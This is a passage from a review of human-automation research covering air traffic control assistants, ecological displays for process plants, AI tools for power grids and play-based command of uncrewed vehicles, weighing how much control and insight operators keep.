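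The differences between the three fields affect how widely the safe default can be used. A train that stops at a red signal is late but safe, so doing nothing is often an acceptable default on the railway. A ship heading for shallow water has no such default, because the danger grows while the operator is silent and the Swedish service can't steer the ship. The air traffic example works only because the imagined system has the authority to turn the aircraft by itself.

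These conclusions come from eight people's accounts of three situations. The researchers chose workshops because such situations are rare in real work and hard to produce on demand in a simulator. They were not concerned with exact timings, and they warn that other cases in the same fields could look quite different.

### Tasks the controller can't delegate

CODA, a project funded by the European air traffic research programme SESAR, takes a more cautious approach. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's assistant, which may take over routine tasks but never the detection or resolution of conflicts. The main candidates for automation are tasks such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, assigning a standard arrival route, giving routine information or preparing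 to hand a flight to the next sector.

The assistant may help with a task only if the task has no direct, immediate effect on the distance between aircraft and doesn't involve a safety-critical clearance. The controller must also be able to see, interrupt and reverse it. The same task may meet these conditions at one moment but not at another. For example, the assistant may help with a speed change that keeps traffic flowing smoothly, but the controller must handle one that keeps two aircraft apart. The assistant may also help with a direct route that shortens a flight when there is no conflict, but not with one meant to avoid a conflict. It doesn't act on any flight involved in a suspected conflict.

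In terms of the six levels, these pairs of actions have the same implementation but different goals. Participants in the Swedish workshop made a similar distinction when they trusted the assistant to probe a route for efficiency but not for safety. The rule looks sensible, but it requires the system to identify why the controller would want a particular speed, and a controller may have several reasons at once. Slowing an aircraft by 20 knots can smooth the queue for an airport and also prevent a conflict ten minutes later. An assistant that identified only the first reason could take over a task it is supposed to leave to the controller.

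Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou assessed six aviation assistants on the two-scale grid, and they think the grid could help show how AI affects people's influence over a system. A single mark on the grid may be too coarse for this, because an assistant can be allowed to set speeds for one purpose but not another, as under CODA's rule.

CODA has three modes, which give the controller different powers over a routine task.

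| Mode | The assistant | The controller |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Does the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over the task | Has to approve first |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes over the task and gives notice | Can veto within a short time, or take the task back |

If the controller doesn't respond, the Reduced Autonomy Workspace counts that as a refusal, so SAS123 goes left and no rule is broken. Proactive-Strong counts it as consent. That is acceptable for a transponder code, but it would have been a poor choice for the border question, because a distracted controller would have approved an exception without reading about it.

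The mode changes with the traffic, the number of routine tasks and the controller's estimated condition. The system rates each of these as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both for the present and for the near future, and combines the two ratings into a score:

score = weight of the present × present rating + weight of the forecast × forecast rating

Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If traffic is medium now and will soon be high, its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. If routine tasks are low now and will be medium, their score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The highest score counts, so if the controller's own score is no higher than 2.4 and the threshold for Proactive-Light is 2.2, the assistant moves to that mode once the score has stayed above the threshold for a set time. To return to Manual, the score has to fall below a lower threshold, say 1.8, and stay there. Without this gap, the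 mode could flip back and forth whenever the traffic hovered around 2.2. (The weights and thresholds here are invented.)

The estimate of the controller's condition may draw on brain activity, heart rate, eye movements, voice and other signals, and a high rating means that the person needs more support. The system can enter Proactive-Strong only if confidence in this estimate is high enough. If confidence drops, the system returns to Proactive-Light, where the controller must approve every task again. This protects the controller's authority, but a loose sensor during a busy period could create extra approvals when the controller has least time for them. Veyrié and colleagues deliberately chose the cautious option, and a trial with failing sensors would show how much this burdens controllers.

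Three measures, each rated on a three-step scale for both the present and the near future, give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. No controller could learn what the assistant does in each of them. The project therefore also uses a decision tree, a series of short questions about the ratings that leads to more automation, less automation or no change. The project's example tree is at most four questions deep, so it has no more than 16 endings. Each ending comes with a reason that the assistant can display, for instance that traffic is about to become heavy.

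The project also held structured workshops with expert controllers. From these, Veyrié and colleagues derived design requirements covering what the assistant may take over, when it may change mode, how far ahead it should show its intentions and which explanations it should give. They describe relief for the controller as an intended benefit that they have not demonstrated. The ban on delegating conflicts was part of the project's concept, so it doesn't independently confirm the doubts in Sweden, but it does show that another team of designers thought the same limit was prudent.

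### How much controllers need to know about the machine's work

The designers of the Reduced Autonomy Workspace claim that, if a system follows their principles, controllers should not need to understand in detail how it works. Otherwise controllers would have to master the machine's job as well as their own, which would bring back the ironies the design was meant to remove. In the draft, Nylin and colleagues compare the controller and the automation to a chamber music or jazz ensemble, in which nobody has to know every detail of the other parts or play all the instruments.

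Controllers may not need to follow every decision an automated assistant makes. They already work this way with colleagues in other sectors, and the workshop participants were content to coordinate a route without seeing the traffic that prompted the request. Requiring people to understand everything a machine does would also defeat the purpose of delegating to it.

The musicians, though, have rehearsed together and know roughly what the others will do when somebody comes in late. The controllers who doubted the second assistant lacked this kind of knowledge. They wanted to know which factors it considered and what it would do if another aircraft changed course, but they weren't asking for its algorithm or every calculation. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that controllers need to be able to form a mental model of an assistant, good enough to predict what it will do, and that the system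 has to provide the information for this at some point. Lundberg worked on both designs, so this qualification of the earlier claim comes from the same group.

The phrase "at some point" allows a compromise. A controller could learn the assistant's rules in training, practise with it on quiet days, and get short questions about goals during a busy shift. The claim would then hold for individual messages but not for the job as a whole. This compromise would suit a task that is separate from the rest of the traffic, has a safe default and rarely changes once begun. The border question meets these conditions fairly well, but solving a conflict between four aircraft meets hardly any.

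A harder problem is that the procedure starts only when the system detects that it has reached a limit. In the example, the system has the border rule and detects that the best turn would break it. If its wind forecast is wrong or it has no record of a closed area, it may find a solution that appears to break no rule, and the procedure would not start. The mistake would show first in the headings and positions, the levels the controller is supposed to be able to ignore. A message reporting no conflicting traffic in the next sector has the same weakness, because a controller who thinks only about the exception has no particular reason to doubt it.

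The designers let controllers look at the radar screen whenever they like, but want the procedure to work without it. That aim is reasonable for a single message, but controllers who never need the lower levels will probably look at them less and become worse at reading them. Someone has to keep that skill if undetected errors appear at those levels. A neighbouring controller who takes the call about SAS123 would catch some of these errors, because that controller has a separate view of the airspace on the other side of the border.

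A useful experiment would present the same facts to controllers in two forms, as a question about a turn and as a question about an exception, and would teach the assistant's rules to only half of them. Some messages should be wrong, for example because the assistant has missed an aircraft across the border. Researchers could then compare how quickly the groups answer and how many bad exceptions they approve. The experiment should also include periods when controllers are too busy to reply. A controller who knows that SAS123 will turn left if no one answers can ignore the message, while one who doesn't know this has to stop and find out.

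## Displays of goals and functions in process plants

Operators of power stations and refineries can't see the process they control, because it runs inside pipes and vessels, so they depend almost entirely on what designers put on their screens. This makes a plant a good place to test which levels people need to see. Some of the most closely controlled experiments compare an ordinary diagram of the equipment with a display that also shows what the equipment is for. Displays that show this purpose come from a method called ecological interface design.

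### Faults that nobody listed in advance

*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) explains the theory behind the method. Operators meet some events often and know how to handle them. Other events are rare, but designers have foreseen them and prepared procedures or automatic controls. A few events surprise operators and designers alike, which Vicente and Rasmussen consider the major cause of life-threatening accidents. Rasmussen's laboratory had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose when people faced unfamiliar situations.

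Designers often choose what to display by listing possible faults and working out what an operator would need to diagnose each one. Such a list can't include a fault that nobody has thought of. Vicente and Rasmussen therefore start from the plant when it is working properly. Physics and the plant's construction then impose relations on the measurements. For example, water that enters a tank must leave it or stay in it. A fault breaks at least one of these relations, whatever its cause. If the display shows every relation that matters to the plant's goals, an operator can notice the break without having heard of the fault. Designers find these relations by describing the plant at each level of Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, from its purposes down to its equipment.

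The method also covers how to draw the information, which should let people see whether a relation holds without doing sums. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the answers also varied more than ten times as much, because some were badly wrong. An operator who is always roughly right will usually do less damage than one who is occasionally wrong by a factor of ten. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that an operator may overlook or misread information on the screen, and they don't claim that judging by eye is always better than calculating.

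### A leak that the valve positions hide

Much of the evidence comes from DURESS, a simulated plant that heats water. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente describe it in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change* as two streams of water, each of which can supply either of two reservoirs. The operator must use eight valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting the demand for water from each.

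| Level of description | In DURESS |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Both reservoirs at the right temperature, and enough water flowing out of each |
| Balances | The mass and energy that each reservoir receives, releases and stores |
| Functions | Flow of water and transfer of heat |
| Equipment | Settings of the valves, pumps and heaters |

The equipment-only display is a diagram of components and pipes, the standard format in industry. The ecological display keeps this diagram and adds graphics for the balances and functions. For the water balance, a line joins a scale of inflow to a scale of outflow. The line is vertical when inflow equals outflow, so the water level should be steady.

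Suppose that 9 litres of water a second flow into a reservoir and 9 flow out to users, and then the reservoir springs a leak of 1 litre a second. The level starts to fall, so the operator opens the inlet valve further, raising the inflow to 10 litres a second, and the level settles. Everything on the equipment diagram now looks normal. The pump is running, every valve is where the operator put it, and the level is steady. The only sign of the leak is that the inlet valve is slightly further open than before, which is easy to miss when demand keeps changing.

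The water balance should come to zero:

water in − water out − change in stored water = 10 − 9 − 0 = 1 litre a second

So 3,600 litres an hour are leaving by a route that isn't on the diagram. On the ecological display, the line between the scales leans, which means the level should be rising, but it isn't. The operator can tell from this that something is wrong before knowing what it is.

One balance won't reveal every leak. If the hole were in the pipe before the inflow meter, the meter wouldn't measure the lost water and the reservoir's balance would still be zero. To detect this leak, the operator would have to compare the flow at the pump with the flow into the reservoir. For this reason, Vicente and Rasmussen want displays to include all the relations relevant to the plant's goals.

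### Students running DURESS

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month study in which two groups ran DURESS, one with an ecological display and one with a traditional diagram. They started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. Individuals differed substantially, but overall the ecological display helped people detect and compensate for faults faster and diagnose them more accurately. At the end, each group ran the plant with the other group's display. Six months gave people time to get used to their displays, which most experiments don't allow. But Borst, Visser and colleagues point out that the six-month studies in process control used students and reported several limitations.

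Other studies that introduced faults into simulated plants also consistently favoured ecological displays, but Hajdukiewicz and Vicente saw two problems with this evidence, some of which came from Vicente's own group. First, a fault might be very difficult for one participant and go unnoticed by another who wasn't using the failed component, an observation they quote from Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1997). Second, a display can produce better results during faults simply because it is better all the time. To show that it helps people cope with unexpected events, researchers have to measure how much performance drops when one occurs.

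They therefore had 16 engineering students, eight with each display, start up the plant 80 times over about 25 hours. Each student had to bring both temperatures and both outflows to their targets and hold them there for five minutes. In the last 20 trials, the researchers randomly changed how quickly all the components responded from trial to trial. The response could be ten times faster or up to ten times slower than normal, and the changes were the same for every student.

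| Change from normal trials to matched trials with altered equipment | Equipment only | Equipment and functions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | +43% | +24% |
| Time to first reach all the targets | +99% | +93% |
| Time spent settling after that | +112% | +58% |
| Largest deviation while settling | +51% | −26% |

The difference in completion time was statistically significant. Most of the advantage came after the students first reached the targets, because those with the ecological display settled the plant sooner. They were not noticeably better at reaching the targets. The ecological display looks better in the last row of the table than it was, because the equipment-only group had smaller deviations in normal trials and the altered trials only removed that lead.

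The theory also predicts that people who can see the functions will keep the balances under control and vary the valve settings as needed, whereas people who see only equipment will repeat the same settings like a recipe. The students' written instructions fit this prediction. After the altered trials, five of the eight in the equipment-only group still described a single way of running the plant, while everyone in the other group described at least two. But when the researchers measured how consistent the students' control had been at each level, they found only a tendency in the predicted direction. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the display works than it is for the theory of why it works.

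Two students in the equipment-only group also did well, because they found simple rules. They set the first heater to match the first reservoir's demand and the second heater to a third of the second reservoir's demand. The rules worked because the target temperatures never changed. In a real plant, the calculation would probably be too hard to do mentally.

### Better information or better graphics

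The ecological display in these experiments contained more information than the equipment diagram and also presented some of it with cleverer graphics. Either difference could explain the results. If the graphics were the main cause, the experiments would provide less evidence about which levels operators need to see.

In their second experiment, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente trained 16 new students on the ecological display for 60 trials, then altered part of it for the last 20. For half of the students, they kept changing the scales in the balance graphics, so the line was no longer vertical when inflow equalled outflow. For the rest, they changed the scales on the individual components by the same amount and left the balance graphics alone. In the first group, completion times rose by 33% and the number of times the plant swung past its targets rose by 190%. In the second group, the increases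 were 14% and 51%.

The students had evidently relied on the shape of the graphics. Anyone who read both scales could still compare inflow with outflow, and two students in the first group worked out the missing relations and hardly slowed down. So at least part of the benefit came from how the display was drawn. The 14% shows that the students were also using the equipment readings. A display of balances alone would probably have helped them less than both together.

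Some evidence suggests that the information is useful without the graphics. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente count a 2001 study by Ham and Yoon among those that favoured ecological design. It tested the content of an ecological display in a nuclear plant simulator, but not the full method with its usual graphics. Its participants were also students. A cleaner experiment would compare four groups. One would see the balances as numbers, another would see them as graphics, and the other two would see only drawings of the equipment, plain for one group and improved for the other. The result would be useful to a plant that can afford to add a few numbers to its old screens but not to redraw them.

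Small samples are a further weakness. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente collected about 400 hours of data in each experiment and used a test of cognitive style to make their groups comparable. The many trials give a good estimate of each student's performance, but they can't make up for having only eight students in a group, especially as individual differences were large in the six-month study.

### Refinery and nuclear operators

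Professional operators have years of practice with their existing screens, so they might gain less from a new display than students do, or more if they understand the plant better. *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) argues that abnormal events cost the petrochemical industry billions of dollars a year, partly because screens don't tell operators enough about the state of the process. Jamieson evaluated an ecological display with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports that his results agreed with many of the laboratory findings.

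For *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations*, researchers visited three refineries and interviewed operators at their consoles. None of the systems helped operators make decisions. They supplied data that the operators had to put together themselves.

Lau and colleagues tested six licensed crews of nuclear operators from a boiling water reactor plant identical to the simulated one. The crews worked with three sets of displays. The traditional set copied the plant's original wall panels onto screens. The advanced set added small trend charts and some graphics to the same diagrams. The ecological set covered only the secondary side of the plant, which includes the turbine, so the results concern the turbine operator in each crew.

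Each crew went through six scenarios, two with each set of displays. Plant procedures could resolve the disturbance in one of the two scenarios but not in the other. The researchers scored the period before the first alarm separately from the half-hour or so after it. Experts wrote the ideal response to each scenario beforehand, and one of them awarded points as the operators worked.

| | Procedures cover the disturbance | Procedures do not cover it |
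|---|---|---|
| Before the first alarm | Little difference between displays | Ecological display clearly better |
| After the first alarm | Little difference | Little difference |

The scores in this table are adjusted for differences in workload. Display choice had no significant effect overall, but the advantage in one cell was significant (p = 0.02), and the pattern accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. Vicente and Rasmussen designed the method for the situation in that cell, in which something unexpected has begun to go wrong but no alarm has sounded. The theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm, but there was none.

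*Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design* (Burns, Jamieson and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar pattern for situation awareness. The ecological displays did better than traditional ones in scenarios the plant was not designed for, where operators couldn't rely on procedures, but had no such advantage when procedures were available. This agreement is reassuring but is not independent confirmation, because the same research programme produced both results.

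Lau and colleagues offer two reasons why the advantage disappeared after the alarm. By then, operators may have had less to work out and more actions to carry out. The designers had also changed only the displays and not the controls, so operators took action in the same way with all three displays. A display that reveals a broken balance doesn't necessarily make it easier to choose the right valve, and Lau and colleagues suggest combining ecological design with explicit support for procedures.

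The comparison with the advanced displays also helps with the question about graphics. Those displays had some improved graphics but kept the equipment diagrams, and operators still did less well with them in the one cell that mattered. The advantage is more impressive because the operators presumably knew the traditional layout from their own plant, and the crews had only about seven hours of training for the experiment. However, every cell in the table rests on six runs per display, and the expert who gave the points almost certainly saw which display was in use. With so few crews, "little difference" may also mean that the study was too small to find one.

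*Ecological interface design two decades on*, a review of applications since 1992, found that designers differ in how they use the method's basic components. A good result for one ecological display therefore doesn't guarantee the same result for another.

### When a meter is wrong

A balance can mislead operators if its measurements are wrong. Suppose the leaking reservoir had instead been sound, but its outflow meter read 9 litres a second when 10 were leaving. The balance would show the same gap of 1 litre a second, and an operator who trusted it might shut the reservoir down unnecessarily. Measurement error can also hide small leaks. If both meters are accurate to within 2%, their combined error could be as much as 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 litres a second, which is enough to hide a leak of 0.2 litres a second but not one of 1 litre.

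Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display has to include every variable in a relation, because otherwise the operator can't tell whether the relation still holds. The display therefore depends on the plant's sensors. If an older plant has no meter on one of its pipes, its owner has to install one or estimate the flow. An estimate based on the valve position would only show what the valve ought to let through, so the display would hide the same faults as before.

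Equipment diagrams also depend on sensors, and they make a bad reading harder to catch. When the screen shows the balance, the faulty outflow meter produces a visible contradiction, which gives the operator a reason to check both the meter and the reservoir. This works best if the individual readings remain visible beside the graphic, because a leaning line alone doesn't show which of the three quantities is wrong.

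A computer could also monitor the balance and raise an alarm. Control engineers have long worked on automatic fault detection, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen leave detection, diagnosis and correction to the operator. Nobody can watch a line attentively for a whole shift, so an alarm seems a sensible addition. But it needs a threshold, and a fault may develop for some time before reaching it.

### Fine control in a power grid run with AI

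Recent work on infrastructure instead proposes AI assistants that select what operators see. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at the French grid operator RTE, describes control rooms with dozens of screens, where operators mostly search for solutions by hand and test them in a simulator. It proposes a single interface organised by task. For each task, the interface would show the problem, its priority, the time left and the available actions.

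One of their examples begins at 7:00, when forecasts show two possible problems. In one area, lines could become overloaded at about 9:00, and the operator has three possible remedies. In the other, an incident could happen at about 8:30, and the only remedy takes so long to work that the operator has a couple of minutes to decide. It is sensible to wait before acting on the first problem, because it may disappear from the forecast by 8:00. The second forecast may be wrong too, but waiting for a better one would leave too little time for the only remedy. An operator with a separate alarm for each area would have to work out which decision can wait, while a list of tasks with deadlines would show it directly.

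A screen that shows only what is relevant to known tasks may leave out the first sign of a problem that nobody has defined as a task, a weakness that ecological design was meant to avoid. Marot and colleagues let operators create tasks and change priorities, but an operator has to notice a problem before creating a task for it. Keeping a permanent view of the grid's basic balances next to the task list would probably be safer.

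*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) considers how much control operators of power grids, railways and air traffic should keep. In one arrangement, AI gathers information and suggests options, and people carry out every action. In another, people and AI both decide and act. In the most automated arrangement, the AI provides simple functions that run by themselves, and the operator combines them to do a job, ideally without looking inside them. But if the system has a fault, people must be able to intervene with "the finest granularity of control". For example, an operator who normally tells the system to relieve an overloaded line would need to be able to open one particular switch.

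This is a design requirement that Leyli-abadi and colleagues don't test. It is reasonable, but the switch is the easiest part to provide. The operator also needs a display of the equipment at that level that still works when the automation fails, and enough recent practice to use it. Marot and colleagues call for regular training and manual problem-solving to guard against loss of skill, which also worried controllers in the Swedish workshop.

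GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid control room, avoids much of this difficulty by leaving the actions to people. It offers operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves, so they keep practising the fine control they would need if the tool failed. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that operators should also be able to enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's.

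More automation would save operators more work but give them less of this practice. It would also make the timing of a failure more important. If the automation stopped at 7:00 in the example from RTE, the operator would have access to every switch in the grid but only about two minutes to find out which action was urgent.

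## Commanding several uncrewed vehicles by plays, goals or waypoints

The plant experiments changed only what operators could see, not the controls. Research on uncrewed vehicles has also varied what operators can set, because one person can't steer several drones, boats or ground robots at once. The operator can instead give each vehicle waypoints (positions to pass through in order), give the whole group a goal, or call up a plan already in the vehicles' software.

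The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US scientific committee's review of research, calls this difference the granularity of control, or how specific the operator's instructions have to be. Waypoints are fine-grained and belong mostly to the implementation level. Goals are coarse, and ready-made plans are in between.

### A play and its limits

The Playbook is the best-known design for giving orders at several levels. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, took the idea from sports teams, whose players learn a set of plays in advance. A coach calls a play by name, and the players work out their own movements within it. An operator likewise calls a play, and the automation fills in the rest. Such interfaces are called delegation interfaces.

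To command vehicles by plays, goals or waypoints, the operator and the machine need the same description of the task, broken down into smaller and smaller parts. Searching an area, for example, might involve dividing it among the vehicles, flying over each part and responding to a sighting. Flying over a part might mean following parallel lanes or a spiral. The operator can leave that choice to the machine, ask for lanes, or ask for lanes at a particular height. The National Academies describe a play as a template of behaviour known to achieve a particular goal, with some choices left open. The operator can make these choices in advance or let the machine make them during the task.

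Emergency Autoland resembles a play, but nobody on board can set its limits. With a delegation interface, the pilots over Colorado could have named another airport and let the system fly there.

Miller and Parasuraman described a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions, including its interface and a scenario of its use. They argued that delegation could improve results while keeping the workload manageable. Experiments are needed to show whether operators do better with delegation, since a scenario can show only that the idea is coherent.

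### Searching for a walker with three drones

Suppose an operator has three drones to search for a missing walker in a rectangle of open country, 3 km wide and 2 km long. Each drone's camera covers a strip 200 metres wide. If each drone takes a third of the rectangle, it has to fly five lanes of 2 km and move sideways four times:

5 × 2,000 + 4 × 200 = 10,800 metres

At 12 metres a second, this takes 15 minutes. The operator could order the search in any of these ways:

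| | Bare goal | Play with limits | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator enters | What to look for, and where | The same two things, the name of the play, and three limits | Two points for each of 15 lanes, plus a height and a speed for each drone |
| Number of decisions entered | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| What the machine decides | Everything else, including the search pattern and what to do after a sighting | Who takes which lanes, heights, speeds | How to fly from one point to the next |

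In the play, the operator might set limits such as starting beside the river, keeping clear of a quarry, and leaving one drone circling over any person it finds while the others go on searching. These limits take little effort to enter and may matter a great deal. If the walker was last seen by the river, the order of the lanes could decide whether a drone finds them in three minutes or in fourteen. An operator who gives only a goal can't set that order, while one who enters waypoints controls it completely but also has to choose heights and speeds that the machine could probably choose just as well.

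After five minutes, the walker's phone company reports a signal from just east of the rectangle, so the search has to move to a new strip, 1 km wide and 2 km long. With a goal or a play, the operator redraws the boundary and the machine divides the strip's five lanes among the drones. With waypoints, the operator enters ten new points, which takes 50 seconds at five seconds each. In that time, a drone on its old lane flies another 600 metres.

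Waypoints are more useful when the operator learns something that the plays don't cover. For example, a local farmer may say that lost walkers usually follow a certain stream. If there is no play for following a stream, the operator can place eight waypoints along it for one drone and leave the other two on the search play. This takes about 40 seconds, but an interface that accepts only plays or only goals would not allow it.

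### Capture the flag with up to eight robots

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people benefit from being able to command robots by both plays and waypoints. In RoboFlag, a simulated game, each participant commanded up to eight robots against an equal number and tried to capture the opponent's flag. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays from a simple version of the Playbook, direct robots by waypoint, or do both.

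In the first experiment, participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised their success rate and shortened the games. In the second, participants did best when they were free to use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an order could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or to several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight.

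People who can use both kinds of order can ignore one of them, so the extra choice could hurt their performance only by taking time or leading them to make worse decisions. With four robots, the benefit of choosing the kind of order that suited the moment evidently outweighed these drawbacks.

The limit of four may have to do with the time each robot takes. Suppose that every robot needs a new order every 30 seconds and that giving one by waypoint takes five seconds. Four robots then take up 20 of every 30 seconds, which leaves some time to consider how to command them. Eight would need 40 seconds out of every 30. An operator could still send them out in two groups by play, but would have almost no chance to use the waypoints. (These figures are invented, and the real game may have been faster or slower.)

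Another possible explanation is that the opponent also had eight robots, which would have made the field more crowded and probably made plans go wrong sooner. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the participant more robots while keeping the opponent's team the same size.

Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model that represented the operator's work as a network of small tasks and simulated it many times with random variation. The model closely matched how workload changed from one interface to another. Such a model could help designers reject interfaces that would overload operators without having to build them first. It would be less useful for predicting whether operators would win, because the close match was for workload.

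The RoboFlag experiments compared ways of giving orders under controlled conditions, which makes them more informative than a list of systems that already offer those methods. But a game differs greatly from a military operation or a search in bad weather. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a contractor working on similar interfaces, described the evidence as a small body of research, partly validated on a relatively simple capture-the-flag task. In the same year, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) called the evidence for delegation preliminary and asked whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. Parasuraman had worked on the RoboFlag experiments himself, so he was unlikely to be biased against them.

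Early results from the US Army's research suggested that soldiers' main duties, such as using the radio and keeping watch, severely limited their ability to supervise even one uncrewed vehicle. A RoboFlag player can attend to the game the whole time, but a soldier with only ten free seconds a minute might need plays much more and have much less use for waypoints.

### When no play fits

Designers have to write plays in advance, so operators will sometimes face a situation that no play suits. This could make a Playbook risky in a way that manual control isn't. An operator who has relied on plays for months may have become slow at placing waypoints, or may call the closest-fitting play without thinking much about how it differs from what the situation requires.

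The National Academies are fairly optimistic about plays. They cite experiments published in 2011 in which plays reduced workload even under conditions the plays had not been designed for. They also cite the RoboFlag study as evidence that plays reduce workload in unpredictable situations. Their summary is a little too simple, because free use of plays and waypoints slightly raised workload in one of those experiments. The findings may be compatible, since calling a play can be easy while deciding whether to call it takes extra work.

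Lower workload doesn't show that operators cope well when a play fits badly. If a third of the area in the walker example were dense woodland, the cameras would show only treetops there. The drones would still fly all their lanes, and the display would mark the whole rectangle as searched. The operator would have had an easy quarter of an hour, but the drones would have missed the walker under the trees. Someone who placed the waypoints by hand might have noticed the wood on the map, or might have been too busy entering 30 points to think about what the cameras could see.

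A missing play is probably less dangerous than one that nearly fits, because the operator notices that it is missing. An operator who has no play for following a stream has to do something else, but if the system also lets a play for open country run in woodland, nothing interrupts the search. Experiments should therefore include plays that fail without warning as well as missing ones.

Coarse control could make it harder to catch failures that aren't obvious. The National Academies warn that it leads operators to queue up more tasks, so they may be less aware of the situation and slower to notice when something unusual needs their attention. They call for more research on this.

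Showing operators everything would defeat the purpose of a play. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation can't save people mental effort if they have to follow everything it does and why. He proposes that what the operator has delegated should determine what the machine reports. In the search, an operator who asked the drones to start at the river would want to know if one of them couldn't, but would not need to hear about every turn. The National Academies similarly compare a play to a contract against which the machine can report its performance.

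This is a sensible way to decide what to display, and more specific than a general demand for openness, but it depends on the operator having thought of the right limits. The search order didn't cover how much the cameras could see, so a drone could report that it had kept to every limit and still have missed the walker. Designers could address this by making every search play report how much ground its cameras actually covered, but they would have to think of other such problems one at a time, as designers of plant displays do when they start from a list of known faults.

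### The work of choosing a level

Finer control lets an operator use knowledge that the machine lacks, but it takes more of the operator's time. In the walker example, directing one drone along the stream takes 40 seconds of the operator's attention, while the other two drones fly unsupervised. That is worthwhile if the farmer is probably right and nothing else is happening. With eight drones in the air, the same 40 seconds would leave seven unsupervised. The operator also has to decide whether to act on the farmer's tip before placing any waypoints, which takes time even if they decide not to.

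One way to spare operators this work is to let the system choose how much help to give. Researchers call automation "adaptive" if the system makes that choice and "adaptable" if the operator does. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo see a trade-off between the two. A system that changes by itself may surprise its operator, but one that waits for instructions adds to the operator's workload.

In an experiment on adaptive help, each participant supervised one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle. The participants identified targets seen from the aircraft, found new routes when the ground vehicle met an obstacle, answered messages and watched for changes on a map. In one condition, they did all of this themselves. In another, the system took over identifying the targets at a fixed point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of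 the changes on the map.

Adaptive and fixed help both improved participants' awareness of the situation and reduced their workload compared with working unaided. Participants noticed more changes on the map with adaptive help than with fixed help. However, no group could decide when to hand over the targets, so the experiment can't show whether the system chooses that moment better than the operator. The help removed one task, but participants still gave the vehicles the same kinds of orders as before.

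The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun of studies that did compare the two approaches. Adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and user preference, but there were few studies. The National Academies also note that operators can become too busy to change the level themselves. This is a weakness because busy operators are the most likely to need a change.

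An adaptive system can also respond too late. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, measuring a person's performance well enough to act on it can take from tens of seconds to many minutes. A drone from the example would fly 720 metres in one minute. The system might therefore offer help after the difficult moment had passed, or take a task away just as the operator had caught up.

They therefore suggest software that lets operators decide before a mission, when they have time to think, what the automation should take over and under which conditions. The search team could agree before take-off that any drone that loses its radio link will finish its lane and return, and that only the operator may send a drone below 50 metres. Such rules are less useful in situations the team did not discuss, and an operator still needs a quick way to override them.

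### Four naval experts and a fleet of uncrewed boats

Researchers in the Netherlands have tried to combine several levels in one design. At TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, developed ways of dividing the work between naval operators and a fleet of uncrewed boats. They started from an eight-step scale that NASA had developed and gave each step a name. The two lowest steps are a person working alone and a person operating a boat remotely with some support. These are the other six:

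| Step | What the person provides | When the person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Mission delegation | A goal for the mission | Never |
| Mission delegation with veto | A goal for the mission | After the machine has begun to act |
| Goal delegation | A set of goals | After the machine has begun to act |
| Play delegation | Goals and constraints | For a limited time before it acts |
| Task delegation | A choice among the tasks it proposes | Before it acts, but it goes ahead if nobody chooses in time |
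| Informed | The tasks themselves | At any stage |

The researchers built one interface for task delegation and another for goal delegation. Two experts in naval operations judged both in a scenario that began calmly and ended with an acute threat. Neither was clearly better throughout, and each had strengths in different situations.

This comparison provides little evidence about which level of cognitive control suits naval operators, because the scale changes two things at once. An operator who moves from task delegation to goal delegation gives coarser orders and also loses the chance to stop an action before it begins. An expert who disliked goal delegation might have wanted to choose the tasks, or might have wanted only to approve them first. Testing an interface that accepts a goal but waits for approval before acting would help separate these reasons.

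The team then designed a mixture based on the four stages of a common military model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide and act. The system gathers information and explains its first interpretation of it, and the operator can look at the unfiltered data. The system then ranks the possible actions and explains the ranking, but the operator can add a different action. It automatically carries out manoeuvres that only keep the boats out of each other's way, but needs the operator's approval for actions that are safety-critical or might escalate a conflict.

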